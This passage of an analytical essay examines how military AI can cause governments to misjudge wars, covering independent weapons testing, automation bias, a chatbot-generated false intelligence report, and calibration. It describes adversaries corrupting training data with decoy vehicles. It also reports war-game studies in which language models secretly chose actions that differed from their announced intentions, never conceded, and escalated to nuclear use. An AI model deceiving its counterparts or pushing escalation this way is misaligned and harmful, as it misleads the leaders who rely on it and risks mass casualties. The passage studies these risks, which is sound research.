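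AI also gives an enemy new things to attack. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, expects enemies to manipulate models, their training data and their users. Suppose Arland retrains its software every month on film from the front, and Besk sets out dummy trucks for Arland's drones to film. If Arland's analysts label the dummies as real, the next version of the software will be more likely to mistake dummies for real trucks. Schneider forecasts that training data will be corrupted but gives no example from a war, so the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on jamming.

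Countermeasures may also spread from one enemy to another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge.

This lesson needs the least adjustment of the four. But a government cannot use it to predict how long an advantage will last, and one lasting even a few months can decide a campaign.

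### Who judges the system

The Bureau of Ordnance defended its own torpedo, and the army's project manager for Patriot reported Patriot's success rate. In both cases, the people responsible for a weapon were also judging its performance. In 1983, Congress set up an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to reduce this problem, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests.

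The same conflict of interest exists for AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon largely relies on companies to assess their own products. Its January 2026 strategy also rewards enthusiasm for AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ranks AI projects by speed and impact. It will base later funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps them, although use is much easier to count. Commanders may lose funding for exercises that do not meaningfully include AI.

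Schneider's war games suggest that people who badly want a weapon to work will overrate it. She put players on the brink of a nuclear war they could neither win nor defuse, then gave them a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system. The instructions said that the scope and duration of its effects were unclear, but players ignored this uncertainty, and those who knew least about nuclear strategy were most inclined to use the weapon. The weapon was not AI, and the players had nothing at stake, but people in a real crisis would be at least as tempted to believe in a weapon that offered the only way out.

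Institutions sometimes judge the weapons they buy or use unfavorably. The unflattering figures on the HX-2 came from a German ministry that was paying for the drones and from the Ukrainians who received them. The tendency to judge weapons favorably still carries over to untested military AI, but independent testing can weaken it.

### American testing since 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the independent test office cut from 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order also ended the office's contractor support. Hegseth said in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons.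 Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up delivery but could also mean losing an "honest broker".

The office recovered somewhat, to 45 authorized civilian posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). But the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Auditors concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". They also heard concerns that the armed services might use fast-track development to avoid tests. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

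Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the test office took its public reports off its website in the summer of 2026. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to check any claim about a weapon, with or without AI.

In the January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told his AI office to arrange with suppliers for the military to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release. He listed testing among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

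President Trump's memorandum of June 5, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave more attention to testing. He ordered officials to produce standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days and to plan a test range for it, if money is available. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring said this change might be radical.

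Trump asked for systems that are both reliable and robust. By his definitions, a reliable system performs as required "under given conditions", and a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not designed for. Arland's drone was reliable on the range but not robust, and a test in one setting can measure only reliability.

Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office to make sure AI systems are safe and directed no money to the task. He did say who should write the test methods, but not who should carry out the tests. They also attribute a one-month deadline for new models to his memorandum, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy. Their point about capacity is stronger, because the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace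 with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Speed against evaluation

Hegseth argues for speed because rivals are fielding AI too and soldiers will find faults that no test would reveal. He wants them to try new systems, report problems within days, and get updates before the enemy can adapt. The HF-1 improved in roughly this way. Slow testing is also risky because the enemy adapts in the meantime, as Russia did to Excalibur shells. Kempkey and colleagues also stress that people learn practical skills in war that are hard to acquire otherwise, such as how to evade countermeasures.

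An army learns from using a technology only if it records what happened. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran war were correct. Even after 13,000 strikes, the latest public figures are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven may be much better now.

They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but by August their deadlines had passed and none existed.

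Kane and Chaudhry want faster security approvals, which can now take 12 to 18 months, and a separate, independent check that a system does what its maker claims. Testers would compare the system with human analysts on real military data, try to deceive it, and repeat the tests for each new version. Kane and Chaudhry expect this testing to speed up adoption, because soldiers avoid tools they do not trust.

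Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that current safety methods cannot guarantee that the most advanced models will behave reliably in military use. Until better methods exist, even a well-funded and well-staffed office could find only some of the faults.

The case for learning through use is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If a drone misses a truck, the army loses a drone and the crew knows at once, but if targeting software marks the wrong building, people may die and the military may not find out for weeks, if ever. Testing is therefore worth a longer delay for targeting software than for a cheap drone.

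### Practice in Germany and China

Germany has moved quickly but in stages. About a year after deciding to buy loitering munitions, it held live-fire trials of the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus. Both passed in November 2026, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). The trials covered only the final approach and the effect of the warhead, so they did not certify either drone for service. The army wants to train with the first drones before certification is complete, and to equip its brigade in Lithuania in 2027. *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company that supplies weapons* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the army chief also watched HX-2s hit tanks at a Lithuanian range.

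The German procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drones passed easily. But Defence24 describes the contracts as tied to strict performance targets. If the army tests the drones against those targets under realistic jamming and in bad weather, the targets could do more to prevent wishful thinking than a published hit rate from a clear day.

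China publishes little about how it tests military AI, which makes a real comparison impossible. Its armed forces last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so they have few chances to learn from using new systems in combat themselves. They probably learn how AI performs in combat mostly by watching other countries' wars and from whatever Russia chooses to share.

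## Where the comparison with military AI breaks down

The US Navy could have found most of the Mark 14 torpedo's faults before the war by firing a few dozen at old ships. Nobody can run a trial like that for military AI as a whole. Armed forces build it into many different systems, change it every few months and can copy it cheaply. They also use it to work out what their enemies are doing, which no torpedo or tank could do. Some of these differences make governments more likely to misjudge a war, and others less likely.

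### One technology in many systems

AI is a *general-purpose technology*, useful for many unrelated jobs, as electricity is. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude's part in Maven, and CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted that the military also used Anthropic's AI in work on nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. After a dispute, the Pentagon decided to remove the company's technology from military operations and allowed six months to do so.

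Governments can count an enemy's planes and missiles, but not its AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that existing measures of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which of them AI has made stronger, and each could expect to win a war. Blainey thought this kind of disagreement made war likely. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that enemy hackers had broken into its systems. So far this is a prediction, and nobody has shown that a war began this way.

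Using one model in many systems also makes it harder to estimate the chance that several will fail together. Suppose Arland has programs for reading satellite pictures, planning supplies and choosing targets, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing badly in the first week of a war. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If all three run on the same model, Besk could make them all fail by learning how to fool it, so the chance could be close to 10 percent. Arland would not discover this by testing each program separately.

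Overall, this difference makes miscalculation more likely. But a theory of quick victory usually depends on one impressive capability, and such a theory is harder to build on software that makes supply, maintenance and staff work somewhat better.

### Updates and copies

An AI system may change a lot within months of being tested, while a torpedo stays much the same. Suppose Besk learns in March that Arland's software can plan 30 percent of supply convoys without human help, and updates raise the figure to 60 percent by October. If Besk still relies on the March figure, it will expect the software to plan only half as many convoys on its own as it actually can.

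Software updates help a government correct mistaken beliefs about its own systems. The US Army had new Patriot software in Dhahran the day after the Scud attack, while the navy took 21 months to fix the Mark 14 torpedo. But an update can introduce new faults, so the owner has to repeat the tests after each one. Updates also make an enemy's AI harder to judge, because outsiders usually cannot see what has changed.

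Copying makes a lasting advantage less likely. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead in AI. Sometimes an enemy can use the same models without spying. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had stopped a user linked to Iran from using Claude to gather targeting material on American naval forces. The US military had used the same family of models against Iran that spring.

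Smaller wars also help spread military skills. Kempkey and colleagues note that 61 conflicts involving states were under way in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They also report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They add that human skill in using drones has spread so far, but not knowledge of AI.

A government that expects its enemy to catch up within a year has less reason to count on its AI to win a long war. But it may also feel it must attack soon or lose its chance, as some French leaders did in 1870. Fast copying therefore reduces miscalculation only if leaders take it into account and do not treat a brief lead as a guarantee of victory.

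### Which uses are still untested

In the war on Iran, the US military used AI software to find and rank targets against an enemy able to respond, so this use of AI is no longer untested. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a moderator described the war as many specialists' first chance to see how the US military uses AI.

Other uses have no such record. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is no large set of data from real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on. Engineers would have to use simulated attacks, which leaves a serious risk of distribution shift, where real attacks differ from the training data. No two great powers have fought each other with AI either.

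Using AI in combat makes miscalculation less likely for the tasks tested there, provided someone records the results, but it may make miscalculation more likely for other tasks. A president who has seen AI choose thousands of targets in Iran might trust it too much in a war with China, which could do far more than Iran to jam and deceive it. Hitler made a similar mistake when he judged from his victory in France that he could defeat the Soviet Union.

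### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

Leaders could hold false beliefs about the tank, but AI, unlike the tank, can also give them false beliefs about the enemy. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report in the spring of 2026 falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

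In Schuler's account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

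The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers expect a report in the standard format to come from people who have weighed the sources, and this one looked like any other. Schuler adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information from AI.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war." CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not comment, and neither did US Central Command at first.

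Boarding the ship probably would not have led to war. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology but did not retaliate by force. The case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. But that dispute lasted more than a month, which gave diplomats time to arrange the search, whereas in 2026 the military was about to board a ship in the middle of a war.

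In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who has run war games, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the evidence.

AI could also help people find such errors. An analyst could ask a second model to list everything in the original intercepts that contradicts a report. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. For now, though, using AI to form beliefs probably makes miscalculation more likely, because officers are adopting it faster than they are agreeing on how to check it.

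### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Keating considers the ship incident a textbook case. Horowitz cites an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. These volunteers did worse than those without the aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

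The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made the same kind of mistake. Horowitz also cites the 2009 Air France crash, saying the pilots trusted the autopilot over their own judgment. That example does not fit well, because French investigators found that the autopilot had disconnected and that the crew did not respond to a stall warning, which is closer to trusting a machine too little.

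A tool that causes automation bias can still reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose Arland's analysts identify the cargo of 1,000 ships. Working by hand, they get 50 wrong, while a chatbot working alone gets 20 wrong. If the analysts check its answers carefully and catch three-quarters of the errors, 5 remain. If they trust it and catch only a tenth, 18 remain. Automation bias adds 13 errors, but the analysts still make far fewer than the 50 they made by hand.

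That comparison may be too favorable to the chatbot. Analysts who can process ships ten times as fast will probably examine more of them, and if they examine ten times as many, 18 errors in a thousand ships would become 180 in ten thousand. Commanders may also act sooner on each report. Keating mentions a similar problem in Gaza, where Israeli personnel reportedly acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender that was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

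### Language models in simulated crises

A leader might also ask a language model whether to fight. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three models would behave if they made such decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

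Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only that player knew it was unintended.

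| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic (large-scale) nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the bottom row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war, but GPT-5.2 reached it both times through the accident rule, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

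No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

The models sometimes misread each other the way governments do. One turn before the end of a 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. The Trump administration may have made a similar mistake about Iran's restraint in 2025.

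These games are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. Every game had a winner, so the models may simply have been playing to win. Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison, although he cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

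Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler design to test which facts make a model favor war. He wrote five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as expected deaths and public support, producing 640 versions. He gave each version 100 times to an older model, GPT-4o mini, which rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The average rating was 35.

Telling the model that the chance of a quick victory was at least 70 percent, instead of at most 30 percent, raised its score by about 23 points. High public support raised it by about 26. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by only about 5 to 10.

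It is reasonable to be more willing to fight when victory is more likely. But the model had to rely on the probability of victory given in the prompt. If Arland's generals gave it their own estimate of an 80 percent chance of victory with the new rockets, its advice would reflect their optimism, and the cabinet might mistake that advice for an independent opinion.

Chupilkin found that public support and the chance of victory also had the most influence on the answers of most other models he tried. But their average willingness to invade ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so a government could get very different advice by changing its supplier.

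### The risk of expecting too little

Reading about many disappointing weapons can also make people doubt AI too much. In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a large increase in the model's ability to hack. If Arland had expected enemy hackers to get such a model a year later than they did, and had scheduled its new network defenses for that later date, its networks would have been exposed for a year.

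Experts have underestimated AI too. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher thought AI was about 45 years away from doing mathematical research by itself. The answers ranged from about 15 to almost 85 years. AI systems were proving long-open conjectures by 2026.

The effect on war depends on whose AI a government underrates. If it underrates its own, it will be less tempted to attack. If it underrates an enemy's, it may neglect a threat, as Israel did in 1973, or start a war against a stronger opponent than it expected.

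Armed forces can also be slow to trust technology that works. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders and repeaters that were already reliable, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a more recent survey, soldiers who needed air support preferred aircraft with pilots to drones, even when both had the same capabilities.

### Fear of a decisive lead

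Some analysts think the first country to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues worry that this belief could lead to war even if it is mistaken. AI might help build better AI so quickly that a small lead became decisive before a rival could respond. A government that expected this might attack first, for much the same reason Moltke recommended a preventive war before 1914.

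Suppose Arland would lose 100 if Besk gained such a lead. Arland thinks it would lose 30 by attacking and would have a 50 percent chance of stopping Besk's program. Attacking is then worthwhile if Arland puts the chance of a decisive lead above 60 percent (0.5 × 100 × 0.6 = 30). But if Besk can retaliate with nuclear weapons and Arland would lose 100 in the war, an attack is not worthwhile even if Arland is certain that Besk will gain that lead.

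One of the main objections to the worry about war over AI is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. They also doubt that cyberattacks or strikes on data centers would stop an AI program, and suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. President Trump takes the AI race seriously and has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that slogan does not show that he expects superintelligence.

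A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only while the attacker thinks the arsenal would survive. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make a first strike look safer. Horowitz doubts AI could do this, because launchers move in the time it takes to pass on their position and strike them, and tracking submarines would require a huge number of sensors. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. A leader who wrongly believed AI had solved these problems would be in a more dangerous position than one who only feared falling behind.

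Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders have accepted the risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could add to the danger. But fear of an enemy's technology can also make a government give way, and fear of bombing was one reason Britain did so in 1938.

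### Calibration

Horowitz wants *calibration*, in which armed forces' confidence in an AI system matches its performance, rather than simply less trust in AI. In his model, people first expect too much of a new technology, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. Disappointments and accidents then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. Experience eventually brings their expectations into line with what it can do.

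Suppose Arland's software marks 1,000 objects as trucks and gives each a 90 percent chance of being one. The software is well calibrated if about 900 are trucks and overconfident if only 600 are. An officer who knows its record can still be well calibrated by treating its 90 percent as 60 percent.

Horowitz accepts that not every technology goes through all three stages, and that people will differ. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, so he recommends training everyone who depends on it, from radar operators to senior policymakers. He also thinks a little too much doubt about a nuclear warning system may be useful. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's report of American missiles was a false alarm.

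Frequent updates make it harder for officers to stay calibrated. If a new version of Arland's software is right 85 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, an officer who still treats that 90 percent as 60 percent trusts it too little. Arland would have to remeasure the software's accuracy after each update and tell its officers the result.

Agreements between rivals could limit the harm from misplaced confidence. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, but a human could still act on a chatbot's false report. Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give governments a place to share information about the systems they deploy, which could help keep an accident from escalating.

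Calibration also requires many predictions that can be checked. Arland can compare thousands of identifications with what its soldiers later find on the ground. It has far less evidence about whether Besk's government will surrender after two weeks of bombing, because there have been few comparable wars and their circumstances differed.
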